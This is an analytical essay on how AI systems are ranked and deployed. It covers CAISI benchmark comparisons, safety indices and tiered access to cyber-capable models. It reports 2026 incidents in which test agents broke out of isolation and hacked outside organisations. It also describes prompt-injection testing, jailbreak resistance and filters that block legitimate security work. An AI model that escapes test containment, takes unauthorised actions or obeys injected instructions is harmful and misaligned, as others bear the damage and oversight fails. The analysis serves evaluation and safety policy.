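CAISI's chart of progress draws one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. This grouping leads readers to notice the gap between the two countries, although it doesn't change any model's score.

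Kimi K2 Thinking's standing depends on which models it is compared with. CAISI's summary stressed that it was behind the leading American models, and it trailed GPT-5, a closed model, on seven of eight benchmarks. But Kimi K2 Thinking is open-weight, and it beat gpt-oss, an American open-weight model in the same table, on seven of the eight. A chart that separated open-weight models from closed ones would have presented the same data as a Chinese success. CAISI did note in its findings that the model improved on the previous best among open-weight models.

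Both groupings are valid. A trade official may need to compare countries, while a company that wants to run a model on its own computers has to compare the ones it can download. The national grouping misleads only if readers treat it as a finding about the models.

### How well CAISI guards against bias

CAISI made its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models more credible by, for example, fixing the list of benchmarks in advance and reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test. It also published findings that favoured the Chinese company. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

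These safeguards don't remove every bias, because an evaluator that fixes its tests in advance can still choose them based on earlier results. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it had known since 2025 that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software engineering and hacking. Those two fields made up 40% of the new total. CAISI had also built two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst.

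A government body concerned with security has good reason to test hacking, so the choice may be innocent. But fixing the list early doesn't rule out bias. Similarly, reproducing DeepSeek's science score shows that the model was running properly when it answered questions, but not that CAISI's software for longer tasks suited it equally well. Most of the gap came from other kinds of test.

The best check is to compare results from evaluators with different interests. SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator, also ranked models from Google and OpenAI at the top, according to a November 2026 report by HK01. The American lead is therefore unlikely to result from CAISI's loyalties. The size of the lead is more doubtful, since other evaluators have published shorter lags than CAISI's eight months.

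### From "most capable" to "responsible"

Companies at the top of a capability ranking are often called "frontier developers". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* defines a frontier model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It defines a frontier developer as any organisation that develops such models, so a company with no safety staff could qualify.

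The term has had other meanings. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, traces its use in the press to about 2018, when several Chinese sources used it neutrally for advanced research. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, made danger part of the definition by describing frontier models as highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Some of the co-authors would have preferred to define frontier development only by its aim of creating new and broad capabilities.

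Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote the responsible development of the most advanced models. The group's name refers to capability and its stated aim is responsibility. Neither is evidence of how the companies behave, but a reader could easily conclude from them that a frontier developer is a responsible one.

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the term "frontier AI". Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue in Jacobin's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) that the idea of a frontier helped Americans justify imperialism and exploitation, and that large technology companies now use it to claim that they answer to no one. Nerlich also quotes Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation, who complained that the British government had let industry set the agenda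 for its 2023 summit on frontier AI. He wanted more attention to people's actual hopes and fears.

These critics identify a real ambiguity, but it is hard to tell how much harm the word does by itself. The 2023 definition used "frontier" as a warning, almost the opposite of an excuse for companies to do as they like. Nerlich compares the term to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, because "frontier" can suggest either pioneering work or serious danger. People also choose such words to suit their audience. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* advises people who discuss extreme risks with policymakers to avoid terms with needlessly negative connotations for the listener.

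Governments have good reasons to concentrate on the leading companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that there are few of them, which makes them easier to regulate, and that society is likely to be least prepared for the most advanced systems. It adds that these companies tend to lead in capabilities, market share and resources, which makes it more important that they adopt good practices. These reasons don't imply that the companies have adopted such practices.

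The same high rank can therefore lead to opposite decisions. Under European Union and California law, being among the most advanced is a reason to watch a model closely and give its developer extra duties. In procurement, a top rank is usually a recommendation. Suppose a ministry wanted a reliable supplier and accepted bids only from companies that California classes as large frontier developers. It would be judging reliability by how much computing a company had used to train a model and how much revenue it had.

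### The break-ins of 2026

Events in 2026 don't suggest that the developers of the highest-ranked models are especially good at keeping their tests under control, as we would expect them to be if capability were a good guide to responsible conduct.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. After an investigation, METR reported in August that OpenAI had intended to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during incorrectly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Reuters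 reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Both companies ranked near the top for capability, and people outside them had to deal with the consequences. A high rank did not guarantee that a developer could contain its models.

It would also be wrong to conclude that the leading developers are the least careful. A weak model can't break into a well-protected company, however badly its developer sets up the test. Developers that run more hacking tests have more opportunities for something to go wrong, and the public usually learns of an incident only if someone notices and reports it.

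Suppose company A runs 1,000 tests, has incidents in three of them, and discloses all three. Company B runs 50 tests, has one incident, and does not disclose it. A would look worse in a list of known incidents, although B's incident rate is almost seven times as high (2% versus 0.3%). If other developers run fewer tests or examine the logs less closely, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that their models are safer.

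The incidents give regulators a reason to pay attention to capability rankings, because a more capable model can do more damage when a test goes wrong. To judge how careful a developer is, a customer needs other evidence, such as how the developer isolates its tests and how quickly it detects a problem.

### Ranking developers by safety

One way to provide such evidence is to rank the developers themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded the safety practices of nine companies in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies with poor grades come under pressure to improve.

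Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

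The Future of Life Institute's grades for companies form another single-scale ranking, which raises many of the same questions as a capability index. The institute converts the grades A, B, C, D and F into 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a move from F to D counts as much as a move from B to A. Yet the first might mean that a company has adopted its first safety policy, and the second that it has improved a good one.

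Averages can also conceal a serious weakness. If all six categories had the same weight, a company with a B in each would score 3.0, and so would a company with four As, a C and an F. The overall grade would mislead someone worried mainly about the category with the F. This matters in practice because existential safety, which covers risks to humanity as a whole, was the weakest category across the industry.

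The ranking also depends on the reviewers' judgement. If the index averages their grades, three of the seven would have to mark Anthropic a full letter lower throughout to put OpenAI in first place. Two could put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI by marking OpenAI down in the same way. The order of the top three is therefore fairly robust to one unusually harsh reviewer, but a different panel with different priorities could change it.

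The evidence favours companies that publish a lot. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, and three of those four received an F. They may have little to report, or the reviewers may have had less information about them. Penalising secrecy is reasonable if the aim is to encourage openness, but then a low grade doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are.

eWeek makes a related point, that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. The companies in first and second place in early July were the ones whose models' break-ins became public that same month. This doesn't refute the index, since the Hugging Face attack came after its publication and the reviewers couldn't have known about incidents that Anthropic had yet to disclose. But it does suggest that a buyer shouldn't treat a high grade for policies and disclosures as a prediction that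 nothing will go wrong.

### Safety tests that measure capability

Another approach is to run safety tests on the models, which avoids relying on company documents. But a model may score well on a safety test simply by being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

The researchers ran a principal component analysis on the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks. They used each model's score on the first component, which accounted for 71% of the variance, as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety test, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They scored every safety test so that a higher result meant a safer model.

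| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
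| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS correlated more strongly with capability than many of them did with each other. Ren and colleagues suggest that whether a test tracks capability may depend on whether it measures knowledge or behaviour. A more capable model answers questions about moral norms more accurately, but it may still flatter its users.

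Someone building a safety index could therefore get almost any ranking by choosing which tests to include. An average of ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench would roughly reproduce the capability ranking, while an index based on dangerous knowledge would nearly reverse it.

The scoring formula can have the same effect. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score. For a single right-or-wrong answer, this is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower averages are better. Consider three models:

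| Model | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| C | 100% | 92% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B gets a much worse Brier score because it is less accurate. C gives its answers with 100% confidence and is wrong 8% of the time, yet it has the best Brier score of the three. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. They recommend the calibration error measure for comparing different models.

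The finding that half of the tests track capability depends on what counts as a safety test. Ren and colleagues include the science benchmark GPQA because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. CAISI uses a version of it as an ordinary science test. Ren and colleagues also include Arena's votes as a measure of how well models match human preferences. Leaving both out would lower the share of safety tests that track capability.

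A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that makes fewer factual errors may be safer for patients who ask it about their medicines, even if the improvement came from general capability. The researchers acknowledge that a high correlation means the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so safety research may be more useful elsewhere.

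In the study's data, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting tricks that bypass refusals. Those models date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may not follow the same pattern. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, by contrast, the American models were both more capable than DeepSeek's and far better at refusing. The most likely explanation is that resistance to such tricks depends mainly on how much work a developer puts into it, which a capability score can't show.

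## How do access tiers decide which deployments count as safe enough?

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model, as are the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the 5.1 versions have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic vets everyone who wants to use Mythos 5.1 directly. The model's capability score is the same for both, so it can't explain this difference in access. The deployments differ in what safeguards they have, who uses them and for what, how Anthropic monitors that use, and who is responsible for any harm.

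### One model, three deployments

Fable 5.1 screens requests in two stages. A detector monitors the model's internal activity and flags requests that look related to hacking, then a second AI model helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8.

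ExploitBench awards up to 16 marks for each software flaw, depending on how far a model gets in turning the flaw into an attack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.6 marks, or about 79%, in runs where the test software prompted it to keep trying. CAISI measured 38.1% for Opus 4.8. A Fable user probably gets less than half of Mythos 5.1's ability on such tasks, though the comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ.

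The safeguards affect ordinary work much less. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable 5.1 probably scored lower because the safeguards intervened on some tasks.

Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. Enterprise customers can use it without qualifying for access to Mythos itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a list of patches has far fewer ways to misuse the model.

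| Deployment | Who can use it | What it offers for security work |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Any paying customer | Finds flaws in source code, but doesn't develop attacks |
| Claude Security | Enterprise customers | Returns findings and suggested patches |
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users | Direct access, with limits that depend on the user's tier |

### Why the user's identity matters

Many security tasks look the same whether an attacker or a defender requests them. Suppose a service receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and blocks 5% of the legitimate ones will block 99 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones. Five out of six blocked requests are legitimate, even though the filter is quite accurate.

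High refusal rates across the leading models are a problem for cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic concedes that Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless work because the company wanted a wider safety margin. If vetting makes malicious requests much rarer among approved users, a developer can loosen the filter for those users and accept the smaller remaining risk.

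### Who gets access to Mythos

Anthropic first offered a Mythos model in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among its partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

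At the time of that expansion, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had made the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June it announced Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, with new safeguards. Anthropic had no outside standard for deciding when these were good enough, so it relied on its own judgement.

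Since October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos through three tiers. OpenAI added two tiers to Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, in August.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Anthropic |
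| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and controlled research on flaws | OpenAI |

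Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individual applicants to show a government-issued photo ID. A security firm that wants Red Team Access needs one of several credentials, such as a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, and can supply public information about its services and a document from recent work. Meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

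The published criteria for refusal are vaguer. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed general reasons, including the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A later version dropped this list. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the programme's page mentions no appeal to an outside body and gives no figures for refusals. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

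Approval also comes with monitoring. Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, though some customers are exempt, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the safety checks on data stored by the customer.

### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would limit the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, to a small group of "alpha testers" (Fortune, 2026). Its safety work aimed to stop malicious users from abusing the model and to stop the model itself from taking unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Vetting users helps prevent abuse but does little to prevent unauthorised actions, because even a trustworthy customer can't guarantee that an AI agent will stay within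 its instructions.

OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra* that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. This had only partly happened when GPT-6.2 came out in November. According to OpenAI, Blue approval reduced Astra's refusals only for users in an organisation that also had Red approval. Other Blue users still had the standard safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, even users in a Red-approved organisation needed Red access switched on.

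OpenAI says it considers identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't publish weights or a pass mark for these factors. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key to protect their account. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and the programme's help page doesn't list refusals or the reasons for them.

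### What CAISI found about GLM-5.2's safeguards

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, so the company can't vet the people who run their own copies. CAISI tested the model for two dangers. An outsider might trick it into harming its user, or the user might ask it for help with something harmful.

To test the first danger, CAISI gave models a simulated workspace with emails, calendar entries and documents, some containing hidden malicious instructions. It used four malicious tasks and three routes of attack, and chose the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

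CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one attack route, with five runs, so CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. DeepSeek's poor results in CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests were therefore a weak guide to how robust other Chinese models are.

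The results on misuse were mixed:

| Test | How GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even when CAISI tried publicly known ways around refusals |
| 10 ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American models |

The first two results are compatible because the ExploitBench tasks don't state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to users' stated intent than to what they ask it to do. The biology test measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

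CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets, including filters around the model. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who downloaded them might. This is a fair comparison for people who run their own copy, but Z.ai's online service could perform differently.

CAISI calls its misuse results a lower bound because it measured only what people could obtain by writing prompts. Anyone with the weights can also change the model to remove its refusals, so the real potential for misuse is probably higher than the tests suggest. This argument applies less to the hijacking tests, since a company that runs GLM-5.2 to handle its own email has a strong incentive to keep the model's defences in place.

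### What a score with safeguards off means

CAISI tested the American models' capabilities in a different set-up, using versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters and other system-level safeguards off but the trained refusals still active.

Evaluators have good reason to test models without safeguards. If a filter blocks a task, the model is marked as failing even if it could have completed it, so the score would reflect the filter as well as the model's ability. Anthropic says that results without safeguards are the most relevant to its risk assessment and reflect what Mythos users with cyber access can do. A government that wants to know what criminals could do with stolen weights also needs these results.

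But readers may wrongly infer that members of the public can get the same performance. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If the public version of GPT-5.5 blocks a share b of these tasks, and blocks easy and hard ones equally often, it gives the public no more help than GLM-5.2 when

40.7(1 − b) = 21.4

This gives a break-even value of about 47% for b, the share of tasks blocked. If the safeguards blocked more than that, the less capable model would be more useful to an attacker. The actual share could be higher or lower than 47%.

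The opposite mistake is to treat Fable's score as a measure of the underlying model's full ability. A buyer of Fable 5.1 should look at results with the safeguards on, since some of the buyer's tasks may trigger them. Someone assessing the danger of a leak should look at the results for Mythos 5.1.

Developers sometimes mix these configurations in one table. Anthropic's comparison for Mythos 5.2 mostly uses Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, but the cybersecurity rows use Mythos 5.2 and list Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". In one of these rows, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber was scored on different tasks, so it would be a mistake to rank the models by that row, although the table's layout makes that easy to do.

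### The case for tiers

Tiered access can give developers time to fix software flaws before attackers have a model that can find them as easily. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

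Trusted defenders may have only a short head start. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) likewise argues that trusted defenders need strong tools before attackers use AI at scale.

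How much a head start helps depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. A bank that updates its software every month could benefit greatly from a six-month lead. A hospital that updates some of its equipment once a year might still be exposed when the lead ends.

Tiers also make harm easier to trace. If someone uses an approved account in an attack, the developer has a verified name, a stated purpose and usually a record of the requests, and it can end the account's access. The prospect of being identified should also deter some people. This helps less if a criminal steals an approved account, so both companies require strong sign-in methods.

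### The case against

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power in the security industry, because they help decide which defenders can use the strongest models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and were among the original Glasswing partners, could use Mythos Preview months before smaller competitors could apply for the new tiers.

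Formal requirements can have a similar effect. A large company may already have the certificates and specialist staff that Anthropic asks for, while a new firm would have to acquire them. Anthropic has tried to reduce this disadvantage with a separate route for small testing firms, access for individuals, and $35 million in credits for open-source software security. These measures help, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

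The companies also have a commercial interest in whom they admit. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. That could encourage it to admit too many customers, or to favour those that might spend the most. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but outsiders can't check without knowing which applicants OpenAI rejected and why.

Access also depends on nationality. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to include more American and international partners. The US government helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier, so a utility in a country it distrusts may be refused even if it needs protection as much as an American one does.

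An independent body could make these decisions easier to contest. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. If it could also review refusals, applicants could appeal to someone other than the company that rejected them.

### What open weights offer

On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on the use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, including Americans, which frustrated customers in the security and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

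Such an order would not have cut off a company that had GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The company could also keep its data in-house, and no developer could withdraw the model or change its safeguards. For a hospital or a foreign government, this independence may be worth some loss of capability.

Open weights also make outside inspection easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it without using Z.ai's service, and other researchers can download the same weights to check its results. They can't do this with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran most of that model's evaluations itself, although it also hired outside testers.

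The same freedom helps attackers. Z.ai can't monitor private copies, identify the people who run them or recall a release that turns out to be dangerous. A responsible company can add filters to its own copy, but a criminal group won't. Defenders who rely on GLM-5.2 also give up a lot of capability, since it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench against 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about risk

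Better evidence could settle some of the argument about which approach prevents more harm. Researchers could measure how many flaws organisations fix during a head start, how often filters block legitimate work, and how often approved accounts are used in attacks. They could also study how much attackers gain from open-weight models beyond the tools they already have.

People can agree on how many attacks access tiers would prevent and still disagree about who should bear the harm that remains. Suppose unrestricted access to a strong model would lead to 100 additional successful attacks a year, spread across all kinds of organisations, and tiered access would lead to 60. If 50 of those 60 hit small clinics and firms that couldn't get into the programme, tiers would reduce the total but concentrate the damage on those least able to cope with it. Some people would accept this because fewer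 organisations would suffer overall. Others would object that the excluded organisations bear more harm so that everyone else can be safer, and might want the developer to give them free protection or compensation.

OpenAI's rules make approved users responsible for staying within the permitted scope, but that doesn't compensate victims for their losses. The security practitioner Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares vetting AI users to the identity checks that banks must carry out, and points out that American law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money. Similar liability for AI developers would move some of the cost of attacks from victims to the companies that grant access. It would also give those companies a reason to turn away applicants who are hard to check, including small firms and foreign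 ones.

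## What can be reported beside or instead of one ranking?

The smallest change would be to rank one system above another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Mathematicians call this a *partial order* because it leaves some pairs unranked.

In CAISI's table of nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scores at least as high as Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on every test. It ties with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96% on PUMaC 2024, a mathematics test. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cannot be ranked against each other in this way, because Opus 4.6 leads on five tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro leads on the other four.

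A partial order keeps exactly those comparisons between systems that hold under any choice of weights. If each of two systems leads on some tests, either can rank above the other depending on the weights, so the partial order leaves that pair unranked.

The rule is too strict to use on its own. Opus 4.6 has 250 more rating points than GPT-5.4 mini, but the rule can't order these two either, because GPT-5.4 mini scored 74% on FrontierScience and Opus 4.6 scored 72%. Adding tests makes the problem worse. Suppose the better of two models has a 90% chance of at least matching the other on any one test. If the results are independent, it will match or beat the other model on every one of nine tests about 39% of the time. With 41 tests, the number behind Epoch's index, that falls to about 1%.

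A more useful version allows only weights that most readers would accept. Suppose each of CAISI's five domains must count for at least 10%. The weights least favorable to Opus 4.6 are then 60% for mathematics and 10% for each of the other domains, and it still leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 82.2 to 79.7. Any weights that meet the 10% minimum therefore rank Opus 4.6 higher, even though it trails on four tests.

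### Ranges of possible ranks

A publisher can also replace each rank with the range of ranks that the margins of error allow. On CAISI's ratings, GPT-5.5 would still be listed first of the four models and Opus 4.6 second, because neither model's 95% range overlaps with any other. The ranges for DeepSeek V4 Pro (772 to 828) and GPT-5.4 mini (703 to 795) overlap, so both models would be listed as "3rd–4th".

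With rank ranges, readers can see which places are settled without comparing the margins themselves. Ranges on Arena's general list would have kept readers from reading meaning into Fable 5.2's fall from seventh to eighth.

Two models' rank ranges can overlap even when one model is very likely ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about a 97% probability of being ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, but "3rd–4th" doesn't show this, so it would help to print the probability as well. The ranges also account only for chance, not for the choice of tests. Opus 4.6 is clearly second on CAISI's scale, but someone who cared only about FrontierScience would rank it last of the four.

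### How General Scales builds a profile

Partial orders and rank ranges remove comparisons that the evidence doesn't support, but they don't help a buyer judge whether a system can do a particular job. A capability profile might help, because it gives a separate level for each ability. The most developed method for building one is in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

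One approach starts with the questions instead of the models. Each question gets a rating from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, according to how much it demands. Eleven scales are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, which also make it hard. With each step up a scale, roughly a tenth as many people should be able to solve the question. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

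Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales would take people too long, so the researchers had GPT-4o do it. Five of them also rated a sample and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86, on a measure where 0.7 usually counts as good.

A model's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. To find the natural-science level of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the researchers used only the 3,785 questions whose demand for natural science was at least as high as any other demand. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of that demand, fitted an S-shaped curve and got a level of 4.3.

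The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If someone repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its level would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. Other models' results don't affect the level either, but they can change a model's score on Epoch's index.

### One question, step by step

Take a logic puzzle. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.)

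1. **Rate the question.** The researchers suggest a demand of about 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.
2. **Look up the model.** DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of a much larger one, has a level of 4.3 in logical reasoning.
3. **Compare the two.** The model's level is slightly above the demand, so it should solve the puzzle a little more than half the time, provided that the other demands are well below its levels.

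Averaging a system's abilities before comparing them with a task's demands can give the wrong prediction. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average level is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25, so comparing the averages would predict success. But the system will probably fail, because the task needs a 4 on the second ability and the system has a 2, which its surplus on the third ability can't make up for.

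Profiles can also explain why one model does well on some "reasoning" benchmarks and badly on others. The small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard part. A typical GSM8K question requires only level 2 quantitative reasoning, while the hard olympiad problems require level 4 or 5. The model scored 59.1% on the science test GPQA, slightly less than on the easy olympiad problems. GPQA requires less reasoning than those problems but also a lot of scientific knowledge.

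Many benchmarks are poor measures of what they claim to test. By Zhou and colleagues' criteria, a good benchmark places a wide range of demands on the ability it claims to test and low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks they examined met both conditions. For example, a set of civil service exam questions was supposed to test logical reasoning, but the questions differed mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they required. An index that uses such a test to measure reasoning partly ranks systems by their general knowledge.

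### How good are the predictions?

For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model to estimate, from a question's ratings, how likely the model was to solve it. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher estimate to a question the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

| Questions | Average score | Typical error in the estimated chance of success |
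|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These are good results for questions the programs had never seen, though the score drops as the questions become less familiar. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did about as well on familiar tasks and scored 0.79 on new ones. The ratings' advantage on new tasks is therefore small, but it was larger on new benchmarks.

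*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The figure probably comes from the paper's score of 0.882 for GPT-4o, but that score was for familiar tasks and isn't the share of correct predictions.

The results also don't prove that 18 numbers are better than one for ranking models. An average gives every question the same chance of success, so it scores 0.5 on this measure however well it orders models. Much of the improvement could come from knowing which questions are hard. But the researchers report that smaller sets of scales performed far worse than the full set, which suggests that the kind of difficulty matters too.

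None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and the most accurate was OpenAI's o1. Few questions in the collection reach level 5, so the best models' levels above 5 are extrapolations. The method would need many harder questions to separate the leading models of 2026. The current scales also cover only text.

### Matching systems to jobs

A profile is more useful if the buyer knows what the job demands. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six fields, from warehouse work to programming, to choose their five most important activities, pick the five abilities that each activity needed most, and divide 100 points among those abilities.

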